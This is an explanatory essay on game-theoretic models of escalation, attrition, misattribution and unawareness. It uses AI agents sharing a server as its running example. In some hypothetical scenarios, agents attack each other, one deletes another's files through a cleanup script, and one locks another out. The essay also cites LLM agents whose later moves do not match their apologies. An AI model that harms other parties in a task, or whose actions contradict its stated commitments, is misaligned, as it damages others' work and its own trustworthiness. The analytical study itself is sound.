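In many crises, each side holds its position while the danger grows, rather than making a single final demand, until one gives way or something goes badly wrong. Schelling called this brinkmanship. Each side chooses how long to risk a disaster that neither intends. Such a contest is a war of attrition, in which each side bears losses or risk until one concedes.

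Sorokin and Winter (2026), in *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation*, analyse a contest of this kind, building on a model in Nalebuff's *Brinkmanship and Nuclear Deterrence* (1986). For example, two agents might each want a server to themselves and keep adding to its load in the hope that the other will leave. The server will crash at a point neither can predict, destroying the work of both. If one agent leaves before the crash, it gets 1 and the other gets 1 plus its stake, which is the extra benefit of winning. If the server crashes first, both get 0. Each agent knows its own stake but knows only how likely each possible value of the other's stake is.

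At every moment, an agent has to compare leaving now with holding on a little longer. If the other agent leaves in the meantime, it gains its stake. If the server crashes, it loses the 1 that it could have had by leaving. It should therefore leave at the point where

risk of disaster in the next moment = stake × chance that the other concedes in the next moment.

Adding up these moments gives the total danger that an agent is prepared to bear. Let *F*(*z*) be the share of agents with a stake of *z* or less, and let *f*(*z*) be the corresponding density. An agent with stake *x* holds on until the accumulated hazard reaches

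*β*(*x*) = ∫ *z* *f*(*z*) / (1 − *F*(*z*)) d*z*,

where the integral runs from the lowest possible stake up to *x*. The probability that the server has survived until then is *e*<sup>−*β*(*x*)</sup>. If stakes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this works out at (1 − *x*)*e*<sup>*x*</sup>, which gives the following results:

| Stake | Risk of disaster by the time it would concede | Risk it actually runs |
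|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 11% |
| 0.8 | 55% | 24% |
| 0.9 | 75% | 27% |

An agent with a stake of 0.9 would hold on through a 75 percent chance of disaster to get 1.9 instead of 1. This is less reckless than it seems, because nine out of ten opponents give up before it does, so the risk it actually runs is much lower. The agent also takes on the risk gradually, and when it decides whether to hold on a little longer, the danger it has already survived no longer matters.

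The agents learn about each other's stakes as the contest continues. Once it passes the point at which an agent with a stake of 0.5 would leave, each knows that the other's stake is higher than 0.5. Holding on risks a crash, which makes it a costly signal of the kind Fearon describes. The signal is believable because an agent with less to gain would have left.

Sorokin and Winter call the probability that someone concedes before disaster the probability of peace. It is

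*q* = 2 ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> (1 − *u*) exp[ −∫<sub>0</sub><sup>*u*</sup> *ν*(*v*) / (1 − *v*) d*v* ] d*u*.

Here *u* and *v* are ranks, from 0 for the lowest stake to 1 for the highest, and *ν*(*v*) is the stake at rank *v*. The contest ends when the agent with the lower stake leaves, and 2(1 − *u*) is the probability density of the lower of two random ranks. The exponential is the chance that disaster has not happened by the time that agent leaves. For stakes spread evenly between 0 and 1, *q* is 0.873, so about one contest in eight ends in disaster.

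The formula has no term for how fast the danger rises. If the server crashes more easily, both agents leave sooner, and the probability of a crash stays the same. Nalebuff had found the same result in his model. It implies that a hotline or a wider buffer zone won't make disaster less likely if it only slows the rise in danger, because the rivals will push further.

This requires both sides to know how dangerous each step is. With stakes between 0 and 1, if both sides believed every step was half as dangerous as it really was, the probability of peace would fall from 0.873 to 0.792. Doubling every stake would have exactly the same effect.

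### Which equilibrium

A war of attrition has many equilibria. In one, A never leaves and B always leaves at once, even if B has far more to gain. B has no reason to stay because A will never leave, and since B leaves at once, A has no reason to leave either. Nalebuff and Riley showed in *Asymmetric Equilibria in the War of Attrition* (1985) that there is generally a continuum of unequal equilibria when stakes are private. According to Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero (2026), either the aggressiveness of one side relative to the other or the number of players who give up immediately remains undetermined, depending on how stakes are distributed.

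To pick out one equilibrium, Sorokin and Winter assume that each side has a small chance of being a "wild type" that never concedes. An ordinary player then has no reason to hold on after the last ordinary opponent would have left, because any opponent still there must be wild. The most persistent ordinary players on both sides must therefore concede at the same point. This leaves only one equilibrium, in which the two sides behave alike if their stakes have the same probability distribution. Sorokin and Winter then let the chance of a wild type shrink to zero. Wild types serve only to select the equilibrium and do not set off the escalation, whereas hostile types in an arms race do.

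The results therefore apply to rivals with no rule about who should yield. If both agents on the server expected the later arrival to leave, it would leave at once, with no risk of a crash. They could follow this rule without knowing each other's stakes, although the server would often go to the agent that needed it less.

### Knowing one's own stakes

Rivals may also be unsure how much winning is worth to them. A government that wants a piece of territory may not know how much it will gain after the expense of taking and holding it. Sorokin and Winter study what happens when each side learns more about its own stake but nothing about its rival's.

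In their main example, each side's true benefit from winning is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and some maximum. If the two sides know nothing more, both act on the average. They compare this with the case in which each knows its own benefit exactly:

| Largest possible benefit | Average benefit | Peace if neither knows its own | Peace if each knows its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.800 | 0.873 |
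| 2 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.792 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.286 | 0.533 |

Better information about one's own stake makes peace more likely in every row, and most of all when the stakes are high. A side gives up sooner if it learns it has little to gain, and holds on longer if it learns it has a lot to gain. The early concessions matter more because a contest ends as soon as one side concedes.

On average, each side plans to bear as much accumulated hazard as before, but in the first row the average hazard by the time one side concedes falls from 0.25 to about 0.17. Both sides also do better, each getting about 1.15 on average with full information, compared with 1 without it. Each could have had 1 by conceding at once, so without information the risk of disaster cancels out the whole value of the prize.

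Sorokin and Winter prove that any such improvement in both sides' information helps if the average estimate stays the same, the two sides start from the same odds, and their benefits are independent.

Larger stakes have the opposite effect, as the rows show. The side that will concede first has more to gain, so it accepts more danger before conceding. In another of Sorokin and Winter's examples, high stakes become more common, raising the average stake from 0.5 to 0.67. This lowers the probability of peace from 0.873 to 0.806 and each side's average payoff from 1.155 to 1.120. In a related result from Nalebuff's model, both sides benefit when conceding becomes less bad relative to winning.

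None of this requires either side to know more about its rival, which sets it apart from Fearon's argument. In his example, A demands too much because it doesn't know how much fighting would harm B. Here, neither side tells the other anything, and a side that learns about its own benefit learns nothing about its rival's, because the two are independent. The result might not hold if both sides wanted the same oil field and neither knew how much oil it contained, because anything one side learned about the oil would also bear on the other's stake.

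Sorokin and Winter cite a 2008 paper by Morath and Münster, who found that revealing the stakes to everyone raised the contestants' payoffs in contests that were partly wars of attrition. That result also depends on which equilibrium one selects.

The model leaves out bargaining, so it does not explain why the rivals fail to make a deal. If they could make offers, a side with little to gain might sell its claim to the other. But the seller would have a reason to exaggerate its stake to get a better price, and the buyer would have a reason to understate what it would pay. So the private information that prolongs the contest could also prevent the sale.

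### When only one side learns

If the two sides start with equally good information and one of them learns slightly more about its own stake, peace again becomes more likely. Under some technical conditions on the distribution of stakes, the increase is half what it would be if both had learned as much. But if one side is already much better informed than the other, a small improvement in information can make peace less likely.

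Sorokin and Winter illustrate this with two sides whose benefits lie between 0 and 1. If both know their own benefits, the probability of peace is 0.873. If one side knows its own benefit but the other knows so little that its estimate is almost always close to 0.5, the probability of peace rises above 0.9999. The ignorant side gives way almost immediately because it rarely expects to gain much, while its opponent often does. If the ignorant side learns a little more, it will sometimes find that its stake is high and refuse to give way, which puts both sides in danger.

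One side's ignorance thus keeps the peace by making that side yield. If both sides were equally ignorant, neither would have this reason to yield first, and the probability of peace would be only 0.8. It is still an open question whether a large improvement in one side's information could do harm when the two start out equally informed, though Sorokin and Winter searched numerically for such a case and found none.

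### The dollar auction

All the players in this war of attrition would eventually give up, however much they stood to gain, but the computer scientist Pierre Lescanne argues that some rational players might never do so. *Rationality and Escalation in Infinite Extensive Games* (Lescanne, 2011) analyses the dollar auction, which the economist Martin Shubik introduced in 1971. In Lescanne's version, two bidders take turns either adding a dollar to their own bid or dropping out. The one who stays in gets the prize, but both pay what they bid.

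Suppose two bidders, A and B, have each bid $30 for a prize worth $20. A loses $30 by dropping out. If A bids another dollar and B then drops out, A loses only $11. B faces the same choice on its turn, and bidding another dollar could still reduce either bidder's loss by $19 when both have bid $300.

Lescanne uses proof-checking software to show that the auction, when bidding has no limit, has an equilibrium in which A always bids and B always drops out, and another in which they swap roles. Both are subgame perfect, which means that neither player could do better by changing strategy at any point, no matter how much they have already bid. It is not an equilibrium for both always to drop out, because then either could win the prize for a dollar. Analysts usually put a limit on the bidding, reason backwards from the last possible bid, and conclude that rational bidders would never start. Lescanne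 objects that a result that holds for every finite version of a game need not hold for a game without an end.

A and B can therefore each justify another bid at every turn by expecting the other to drop out. If both keep reasoning this way, the bidding never ends, although each bid is consistent with one of the equilibria. Lescanne concludes that endless escalation can be rational.

However, A's bids and B's bids fit different equilibria. A bids because it expects B to drop out at the next turn. When B bids instead, A keeps the same expectation, even after being wrong fifty times. An agent that used Bayes's rule and had given even a small probability to a stubborn opponent would have changed its mind long before then. Lescanne more or less concedes this when he writes that an escalating agent lacks the reflective mind needed to revise its beliefs.

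Two years later, in *A simple case of rationality of escalation*, Lescanne (2013) acknowledged that a bidder could learn from its opponent's past moves, and that the "blindness" of his agents was perhaps not entirely realistic. He proposed a simpler game to avoid the problem. Two players take turns to stop or continue, and whoever stops first gets 0 while the other gets 1. A player can rationally continue as long as they believe the other will eventually stop, and no finite number of turns can prove that belief wrong. But continuing carries no penalty, so although the players may go on forever, the harm never rises, and this is not escalation in the sense of a conflict that gets worse.

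Bidding wars can be long and expensive even when neither bidder is wrong about the other. Suppose that in the auction for $20, each bidder drops out with a probability of 5 percent at every turn. Another bid costs a dollar and brings a 5 percent chance of winning $20, so bidding and dropping out are equally good, and this too is an equilibrium. The two bid $19 between them on average, and in about one auction in eight their bids reach $40. The bidding is certain to end, but it can cost both of them more than the prize is worth. This might explain some of the long bidding wars in experiments with people, although those players may also have been stubborn or confused.

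These bidders already know what the prize is worth to each other, but not what the other will do next, so better information about stakes would not help them. Lescanne suggests that they could avoid escalation by communicating. But each bidder wants the other to think that it will never drop out, so neither has much reason to believe what the other says.

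## Unclear interference: accident, mistake or attack

Bidders in a dollar auction can see each other's bids, but an agent that finds its files gone may not know what the other agents on the server did, even if it knows exactly who they are and what they want.

In the prisoner's dilemma version of the server game, each agent gets 4 if both hold back and 2 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Restraint can be worthwhile when the game is repeated. The best-known rule for repeated games is tit-for-tat, in which an agent holds back in the first round and then copies the other agent's previous move.

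Suppose both agents use it, and in round 5 B attacks by mistake, perhaps because of a bug in a script.

| Round | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | holds back | holds back |
| 5 | holds back | attacks by mistake |
| 6 | attacks | holds back |
| 7 | holds back | attacks |
| 8 | attacks | holds back |

A retaliates in round 6 for the mistake, and B retaliates in round 7 for A's attack. Without another mistake, they will take turns attacking forever, averaging 2.5 a round instead of 4. A second mistake can restore peace if an agent that was due to attack doesn't. It can also make things worse if an agent that was due to hold back attacks, because both will then attack in every round until there is another mistake.

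To see where this leads, follow one move backwards. A's move in round 10 copies B's move in round 9, which copies A's move in round 8, and so on back to round 1, when both agents meant to hold back. If each move goes wrong with probability *e*, an agent holds back in round *n* whenever the number of mistakes along this chain is even. The probability of that is

½ + ½(1 − 2*e*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If 1 percent of moves go wrong, the probability that each agent holds back is 91 percent in round 10, 68 percent in round 50 and 57 percent in round 100, and it approaches 50 percent in the long run. Rarer mistakes only delay this decline, which takes about ten times as long at one mistake in a thousand moves. Because the agents' moves in any one round belong to separate chains, all four combinations of moves end up equally likely, and the average payoff is 2.75, the same as if both agents tossed coins.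 The same arithmetic applies if the agents always do what they intend but misread each other's moves at the same rate.

A should let B's mistake pass unless it cares very little about the next round. By retaliating, it gets 5 instead of 4 in round 6, but then 0 instead of 4 in round 7. Other rules prevent the feud. Under tit-for-two-tats, an agent attacks only after two attacks in a row, so a lone mistake sets off nothing. Under "perfect" tit-for-tat, also known as win-stay, lose-shift, an agent holds back if both agents did the same thing in the last round and otherwise attacks. After B's mistake, both attack once and then hold back again. With mistakes in 1 percent of moves, two agents that follow this rule hold back 97 percent of the time.

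But an opponent can exploit such rules. It can attack tit-for-two-tats in every other round and call each attack an accident. It can attack perfect tit-for-tat in every round and get a payoff of 5 half the time. An agent that can't tell accidents from attacks may therefore have to punish some accidents.

### A price war that nobody started

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) studies how a cartel can police itself when demand is uncertain. The firms keep the price high by limiting how much they produce, but each could gain by secretly producing more. No firm can see how much the others produce. They see only the market price, which falls if a firm cheats but also if customers happen to buy less.

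The firms in the model agree on a trigger price and restrict their output while the market price stays above it. Once the price drops below it, they enter a price war for a fixed time, in which each firm produces the output that is best for it when nobody is holding back. Then they all restrict their output again.

Let *π<sub>c</sub>* be a firm's expected weekly profit while the cartel holds and *π<sub>w</sub>* its profit during a price war. Let *F* be the weekly chance that the price falls below the trigger, *β* the value today of a dollar next week, and *T* − 1 the length of a war in weeks. The cartel is then worth

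*V* = *π<sub>w</sub>* / (1 − *β*) + (*π<sub>c</sub>* − *π<sub>w</sub>*) / (1 − *β* + (*β* − *β*<sup>*T*</sup>)*F*)

to the firm. The first part is what it would earn if the price war never ended, and the second is what it gains from the periods of restraint. Producing a little more raises *π<sub>c</sub>* but also raises *F*. In equilibrium the two effects exactly cancel, so no firm wants to change its output.

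Suppose that cheating for one week would earn a firm an extra $5 million but raise the chance of a price war from 2.5 to 20 percent. A war lasts ten weeks and costs the firm $4 million a week. Cheating would then add about $6 million to the firm's expected losses, so it wouldn't pay. That figure is 17.5 percent of $40 million, or $7 million, less about $1 million because another war might have broken out in those weeks anyway. If wars lasted only five weeks, the added loss would be about $3 million and cheating would pay.

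In Green and Porter's model, no firm cheats, but price wars still break out whenever demand is weak enough. Each firm knows the others' costs and can see that cheating would be unprofitable for them, so it can infer that they have kept to the agreement and that a low price reflects only weak demand. Green and Porter explain why it is still rational for the firms to start a price war. Once the others have raised their output, a firm that kept its own low would only lose money. And if the firms were known to ignore low prices, cheating would carry no penalty, so they could no longer trust each other to limit output.

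When the price drops, all the firms would gain if they could agree to skip the war this once. They cannot do so in the model, and if they expected to be able to, the threat of war would no longer deter them.

The missing information causes the fighting here, without any change in the firms' goals. In earlier models where firms had no uncertainty about demand, the threat of punishment deterred cheating so well that no firm ever had to carry it out. The firms here already know each other's goals and even what the others have done, but they lack a record of output that would let them respond to cheating and to nothing else.

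Green and Porter admit that the conditions are narrow. The industry has to be stable, and the firms must be unable to punish one suspect without punishing everyone. Green and Porter thought American rail freight in the 1880s came close to meeting these conditions. Estimates for that cartel resembled one of their examples, in which a price war breaks out about once a year and lasts ten weeks. In their model, such price wars help sustain the cartel, although observers had usually taken them as a sign that a cartel was collapsing.

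### Why spirals start, and why they end

The firms in the cartel fight without suspecting each other of anything, unlike the states in Jervis's spiral model. In *Cycles of Conflict*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2014) point out that the spiral model explains how conflicts start but not how they stop, although nearly all do.

In their model, two groups take turns, and each turn brings a new leader. The leader knows only whether the other group's last move looked peaceful or hostile. The leader responds to that move, then makes another, which the other group's next leader responds to. Hostile moves always look hostile, and peaceful moves occasionally do too. There is also a small chance that a group is a hostile type.

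With the stag hunt payoffs from the server game, for example, a leader that attacks can expect an attack in return, which is worth 2. A peaceful move is worth 4 if the other group is normal and reads it correctly, and 0 otherwise. A leader should therefore make a peaceful move if it thinks the other group is less than about 50% likely to be hostile.

Suppose that the other group has a 10 percent chance of being hostile, and that one peaceful move in a hundred looks hostile. If the first move looks hostile, the leader who sees it concludes that the other group is 92 percent likely to be hostile, and attacks. The other group's next leader sees a real attack, doesn't know that it was a response, and attacks too, so one misread move has started a spiral between two groups that may both prefer peace.

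Later leaders have less reason to be so sure. A leader who sees a hostile-looking move in period *t* knows that the trouble could have begun with a misreading in any earlier period. Let *μ*<sub>0</sub> be the initial chance that the other group is hostile and *π* the chance of misreading a peaceful move. The leader's belief that the other group is hostile is then

*μ<sub>t</sub>* = *μ*<sub>0</sub> / (*μ*<sub>0</sub> + (1 − *μ*<sub>0</sub>)(1 − (1 − *π*)<sup>*t*</sup>)).

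The term (1 − *π*)<sup>*t*</sup> is the chance that nobody has misread anything so far. It shrinks over time, so conflict becomes likely even between normal groups and is therefore weaker evidence about the other side. In the example, the belief falls to 69 percent in period 5 and 54 percent in period 10. In period 12 it drops just below the threshold, and the leader makes a peaceful move despite what it has seen. If the other group is normal and reads the move correctly, peace returns and the count restarts from zero.

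It might seem that making misreadings rare enough would solve the problem. For two normal groups, the example gives these results:

| Chance of misreading a peaceful move | Periods between attempts at peace | Share of moves that look hostile |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | 9.7% |
| 1% | 12 | 6.3% |
| 0.1% | 118 | 5.7% |

When misreadings are rare, spirals seldom start, but each one lasts much longer because a hostile-looking move is then very convincing evidence of hostility. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that as the chance of a misreading falls to zero, the loss from conflict vanishes only if the chance that a group is hostile also falls to zero.

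All this depends on the leaders remembering little. A group that knew it had struck first, in response to a peaceful move, would realise that the attacks on it since then were only retaliation and would stop. Acemoglu and Wolitzky concede that people have history books, but note that the two sides in a war often disagree about who began it. Their result still holds if leaders can see any fixed number of past moves, although peace then no longer returns at regular intervals. If leaders don't know how much time has passed, they try peace at random instead.

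The paper mentions Northern Ireland, the Balkans and Colombia, where a power-sharing agreement in 1957 ended a long series of civil wars. These examples illustrate the model but do not test it. Wars also end because one side wins or both run out of money, and the model includes neither possibility.

### When the attacker is unknown

The groups in that model know who their opponent is. In 1998 the US Department of Defense found that someone was breaking into its computers while it prepared for possible military action against Iraq. The attacks seemed to come from Abu Dhabi, and investigators at first blamed Iraq. The United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi before discovering that the attackers were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

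Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky call this misidentification in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (2020). They distinguish it from a false alarm, where the defender perceives an attack that did not happen, and from a detection failure, where the defender does not notice a real attack. Iran had a detection failure with the Stuxnet worm, which damaged its centrifuges for more than a year while its engineers suspected faulty parts. The Democratic National Committee had a false alarm in 2018, when it reported a suspected Russian intrusion to the FBI. The intruders turned out to be hackers whom the party's Michigan branch had hired to test its defences.

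In their model, several potential attackers face one defender. At most one of them gets an opportunity to attack, and the defender then sees a sign that may point to the right culprit, to the wrong one or to nobody. It wants to retaliate against the guilty party only, so it strikes back if it is sure enough. How sure it can be depends on the quality of the sign and also on how often each suspect attacks. If one suspect becomes more aggressive, the defender blames it for more of the attacks. The others then run less risk of retaliation, so they attack more as well. (An attacker can also plant evidence against a likely suspect, as American officials say Russian military intelligence did when it used North Korean internet addresses to attack the 2018 Winter Olympics.)

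This link between suspects means that better detection can lead to more attacks. In one of the paper's examples, a defender has two rivals, A and B, and retaliates only if it is at least 75 percent sure who attacked. A attacks at 80 percent of its opportunities and B at half. The defender misses a third of all attacks. When it detects an attack by A, the sign always points to A. When it detects an attack by B, the sign is equally likely to point to either rival. A sign that points to A is therefore right 76 percent of the time, just enough for the defender to retaliate, and a sign that points to B is always right.

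Now the defender improves its sensors and detects every attack by A, but the attacks it used to miss appear to come from B. A sign that points to B is now right only 38 percent of the time, so the defender stops acting on it. B no longer risks retaliation and attacks at every opportunity. B's attacks then account for more of the signs that point to A, which cuts the reliability of those signs from 76 to 62 percent, and the defender stops acting on them too. Both rivals now attack whenever they can, and the defender never retaliates.

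Evidence can make an attack more likely even if it is never wrong. In another example, a defender faces a single possible attacker and retaliates if it is at least 50 percent sure that an alarm is real. It then learns to recognise a snippet of code that only this attacker uses, but finds it in only a quarter of attacks. An alarm without the snippet now seems more likely to be false, so the defender responds to it less often. As a result, the chance that the attacker strikes rises from a quarter to a third.

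Both examples assume that the attackers know how good the defender's detection is; improving it secretly could only help. Baliga and colleagues also show that some improvements strengthen deterrence even when everyone knows about them, such as reducing false alarms or catching more attacks that the defender can attribute to the right attacker. But a defender is better off missing an attack than detecting it without enough confidence to retaliate against the attacker, because detecting such attacks makes the evidence against everyone else less clear.

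The defender in the first example was behaving rationally before it improved its sensors, yet 24 percent of its retaliations after a sign pointing to A hit an innocent party. The model ends with the retaliation, so a party hit by mistake cannot strike back.

Edwards, Furnas and colleagues (2017), in *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame*, consider what can happen next. The victim of an attack decides whether to blame its suspect, either with a public accusation or by hitting back. If the suspect is vulnerable to blame, the victim gains *g*. If it isn't, because the proof is too weak or there is no good way to hurt it, blaming it costs the victim *C*. Doing nothing costs *n*, which includes public anger at a government that fails to respond. A victim that is unsure should assign blame if it thinks the chance that the suspect is vulnerable is above

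(*C* − *n*) / (*g* + *C*).

If *g* is 4, *C* is 6 and *n* is 1, this threshold is 50 percent. If public anger raises *n* to 4, the threshold falls to 20 percent. A government under pressure to act can therefore be right, given its own costs, to accuse a suspect even when the accusation will probably fail.

When *n* is small and the suspect is out of reach, the victim does better to tolerate the attack, even if it knows who was responsible. Edwards and colleagues give the example of Syria, which did not immediately acknowledge that Israel had destroyed a nuclear facility it was building. They conclude that a victim rarely benefits from better attribution. That is true if blame can't hurt the attacker, but it seems too strong for other attackers, because in the same model a vulnerable attacker may hold back if it thinks the victim is likely to know enough to blame it.

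An accident can break the peace between two countries if the victim is confident enough to blame the other country and that country then finds it worthwhile to attack in return. A country that cannot identify its attackers well enough to deter them may also be tempted to attack first, because it is likely to be attacked anyway and has little to lose. Edwards and colleagues argue both points informally, since their model covers only one attack and one response.

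### How people play when moves go wrong

*Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012) tested how people handle such errors. In the experiment, 384 people recruited at Harvard played repeated prisoner's dilemmas in pairs. After each round, the game had a seven-in-eight chance of continuing. In most versions, the computer changed one move in eight to its opposite. It told players when it had changed their own move but not when it had changed their partner's, so a player who saw a defection could not tell whether the partner had meant it.

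Players could cooperate by paying a cost to give their partner a larger benefit. When the benefit was only 1.5 times the cost, permanent defection was the only equilibrium, and players cooperated 32 percent of the time. When the benefit was at least twice the cost, cooperation could also be an equilibrium, and players cooperated between 49 and 61 percent of the time.

The errors made people more patient. In the noisy games that could support cooperation, players kept cooperating after a partner's first defection in 63 to 77 percent of cases, compared with 13 to 42 percent in similar games without errors. They were also somewhat more willing to return to cooperation after it had broken down, doing so in 18 to 33 percent of the following rounds, compared with 6 to 28 percent without errors.

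Relatively few people used plain tit-for-tat. The most common cooperative strategies punished only after two or three defections, and some of these, such as tit-for-two-tats, then gave the partner another chance. These lenient strategies earned more than permanent defection wherever cooperation could be an equilibrium. Many players still defected all the time, which did badly in these games but would have been the right choice if most of their partners had done the same. Perfect tit-for-tat was not popular either, although it does well in theory. Fudenberg and colleagues had suspected that people would find it odd to cooperate just after both sides had defected, as this strategy requires.

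Leniency did not prevent cooperation from falling when errors became more frequent. When the benefit of cooperating was highest, people cooperated 78 percent of the time with no errors and 82 percent when one move in sixteen went wrong, but 59 percent when one in eight did. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one repeat of the study, which succeeded.

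Players in this experiment had an advantage over the leaders in *Cycles of Conflict*. Because the computer told them about their own errors, they could often guess that a partner's defection was retaliation for something they had not meant to do.

### Language models

Language models can play erratically even when no experimenter alters their moves. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, a 2026 paper, matched models' moves in ten-round games to the simple rule that fitted them best. The models departed from that rule in 7 to 21 percent of rounds, with Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano at the top of the range. Two tit-for-tat players who made random mistakes in 21 percent of their moves would cooperate only 53 percent of the time by round 5. But a model that departs from a simple rule may be following a more complicated one, so the departure rates are only a rough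 guide to how often models make mistakes. An experimenter could find out how models respond to real mistakes by reversing their moves at a known rate, as Fudenberg and colleagues did with people.

Whether interference was an accident, a mistake or an attack matters because trust is hard to repair once broken. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) cites earlier experiments that found this for both people and language models. An agent that attacked by mistake could apologise, but its victim would have to decide whether to believe the apology. *From Apology to Action* (2026) gave agents running on four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the chance to apologise in a prisoner's dilemma, and found that their later moves sometimes matched their apologies and sometimes did not.

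## Unknown presence: agents that do not know others exist

Before an agent can ask whether an attack was deliberate, it has to consider that another agent might exist. Game theorists use different models for an agent that suspects others exist and an agent that is unaware of the possibility.

### The odds of having company

*Population uncertainty and Poisson games* (Myerson, 1998) develops a general class of games in which the players do not know how many players there are. One of its examples is a large election. These games extend Harsanyi's lottery so that it draws the number of players as well as their types.

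Milchtaich points out that a player has evidence about the number of players that an outsider lacks, because the player knows that it is in the game. Suppose a game is equally likely to have one player or a million identical ones. An outsider would put the chance of the large game at one half. For a player, the odds that others exist are a million to one, because the large game has a million players in its position and the small game has only one.

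The same reasoning applies to a server that is equally likely to run one agent or two. If the agents are identical, each should put the chance of company at two-thirds. In general,

probability of *n* − 1 others ∝ *n* × prior probability of *n* players.

Myerson paid special attention to games in which the number of players follows a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of many independent and individually unlikely events, such as calls reaching a switchboard. If an outsider expects three players on average in such a game, each player expects three others, because the evidence from its own presence exactly makes up for not counting itself. Milchtaich shows that no other distribution has this property.

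Whether an agent attacks can depend on how likely it thinks it is that another agent is present. Suppose half of all agents are hostile. In the stag hunt version of the server game, a peaceful agent that knew another agent was present would attack, because even if every other peaceful agent held back, attacking would be worth 2.5 on average and holding back 2. If the agent might be alone, it risks wasting effort worth 0.75 by locking the server, so it should attack only if the probability that another agent is present is above 60 percent. It would therefore hold back if it used the outsider's probability of one half, but it attacks if it uses the correct probability of two-thirds.

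Uncertainty about the number of rivals often makes a contest less wasteful. *Contests with a stochastic number of players* (Lim and Matros, 2009) studies a contest in which each rival turns up with some probability and a player's chance of winning is proportional to what it spends. If two players are certain to turn up, each spends a quarter of the prize's value, so together they waste half of it. If ten players might each turn up with a probability of one in five, the average number is still two, but each one who turns up spends only 19 percent of the prize's value, and total spending averages 38 percent. *A note on Poisson contests* (Kahana and Klunover) proves a similar result for contests where the number of players follows a Poisson distribution and players expect at least two contestants.

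Lim and Matros also find that the players who turn up can spend more in total than the prize is worth. In this example, that requires at least six players to turn up, which happens in fewer than one contest in a hundred.

People seem to respond to uncertainty about how many others are present. *An Experimental Study of Uncertainty in Coordination Games* found that not knowing the number of players affected participants' choices more than not knowing the economic facts that determined their payoffs.

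### Possibilities that are not on the list

Being unaware of something differs from not knowing about it. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) gives the example of a doctor fifty years earlier who was unaware of AIDS because she had never foreseen such a disease. If someone had asked her what AIDS was, she would have known that she didn't know.

Economists usually model uncertainty with a list of all the states the world might be in. An agent knows something if it is true in every state the agent considers possible. Dekel and colleagues proved that, under a few conditions that seem hard to deny, no agent in such a model can be unaware of anything.

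An agent that is unaware there might be a second agent on the server is presumably also unaware of its own unawareness. If an agent is unaware of something, it doesn't know that it doesn't know it, so this agent doesn't know that it doesn't know of its own unawareness. But no agent can know that it is unaware of a second agent, because to know this it would have to think of one. The statement "the agent does not know of its own unawareness" is therefore true in every state. The standard model rules out an agent that doesn't know this statement, because in that model an agent knows whatever is true in every state it considers possible.

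In symbols, let *E* be the states in which there is a second agent, *U* the states in which our agent is unaware of something, *K* those in which it knows something, ¬ "not", and Ω all the states. Then

*U*(*E*) ⊆ *U*(*U*(*E*)) ⊆ ¬*K*(¬*K*(*U*(*E*))) = ¬*K*(Ω),

and ¬*K*(Ω) is empty in the standard model, so *U*(*E*) is empty too.

Dekel and colleagues attribute the problem to the list of states, which has to serve as both the analyst's and the agent's description of the world. An agent that has never thought of a second agent should have a less complete list than the analyst.

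Some theorists dispute the result. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) argues that the proof does not establish its conclusion, and that standard models can represent two of three notions of awareness. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, rejects the premise that an unaware agent knows whatever is true in every state, and proposes a revised premise that allows unawareness in a standard model.

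*Dynamic Unawareness and Rationalizable Behavior* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2012) shows that treating unawareness of a possibility as a belief that its probability is zero can predict the wrong behaviour. In the paper's example, a decision-maker has to choose between two policies, one suited to normal conditions and the other to unusual ones. An expert knows the conditions, wants the same outcome as she does and would lose a lot by lying. The expert recommends the policy for unusual conditions. If the decision-maker had thought of those conditions but given them a probability of zero, this advice would change her mind, because nothing else could explain it. If she has never thought of them, she can only conclude that the expert is behaving irrationally, and she ignores the advice.

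### Meeting a player who was not in the game

*Games with Incomplete Awareness* (Feinberg, 2005) and *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2007) use several games to describe a single situation. One game contains everything that can happen. Others contain what each player thinks can happen, what it thinks the other players think can happen, and so on. A player's version may leave out some moves or even some players. Each player does as well as it can in the game it believes it is playing.

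A player who is unaware of another player still needs payoffs for its own version of the game. Feinberg's *Games with Unawareness* (2020) requires these to match the payoffs in the full game for some action by the missing player, so that action is built into the payoffs the unaware player sees. Halpern and Rêgo had objected to an earlier form of this rule because it is unclear what the missing player's action should be.

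A small game on the server shows how this can lead to a fight. Agent A is converting a program and has never considered that anyone else might be there. Agent B is running tests on the old version. A can speed up its work with a cleanup script that deletes old files whenever they appear, but the script would ruin B's tests.

| What happens | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| A works without the script | 6 | 6 |
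| A runs the script, B gives up | 8 | 0 |
| A runs the script, B locks A out | 0 | 3 |
| A runs the script, B complains, A stops the script | 5 | 5 |
| A runs the script, B complains, A keeps it running | 3 | 1 |

A's version of the game does not include B. A expects a payoff of 6 without the script and 8 with it, so it runs the script. If A had known about B, it would have expected the script to lead to a complaint and a payoff of 5, and would have worked without it.

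B now finds its tests ruined. If B assumes that A knows about it, B will reason that a peaceful agent would never have run the script, so A must want B gone and would ignore a complaint. Given that belief, B's best choice is a lockout. But if B thinks it more likely than not that A is peaceful and doesn't know B exists, B should complain.

Two peaceful agents that could have had 6 each may therefore end up with 0 and 3. A's unawareness is enough to cause the damage, but the lockout happens only because B fails to allow for A's unawareness. (The three AI agents in Anthropic's turf-war experiment also began their work unaware of each other.)

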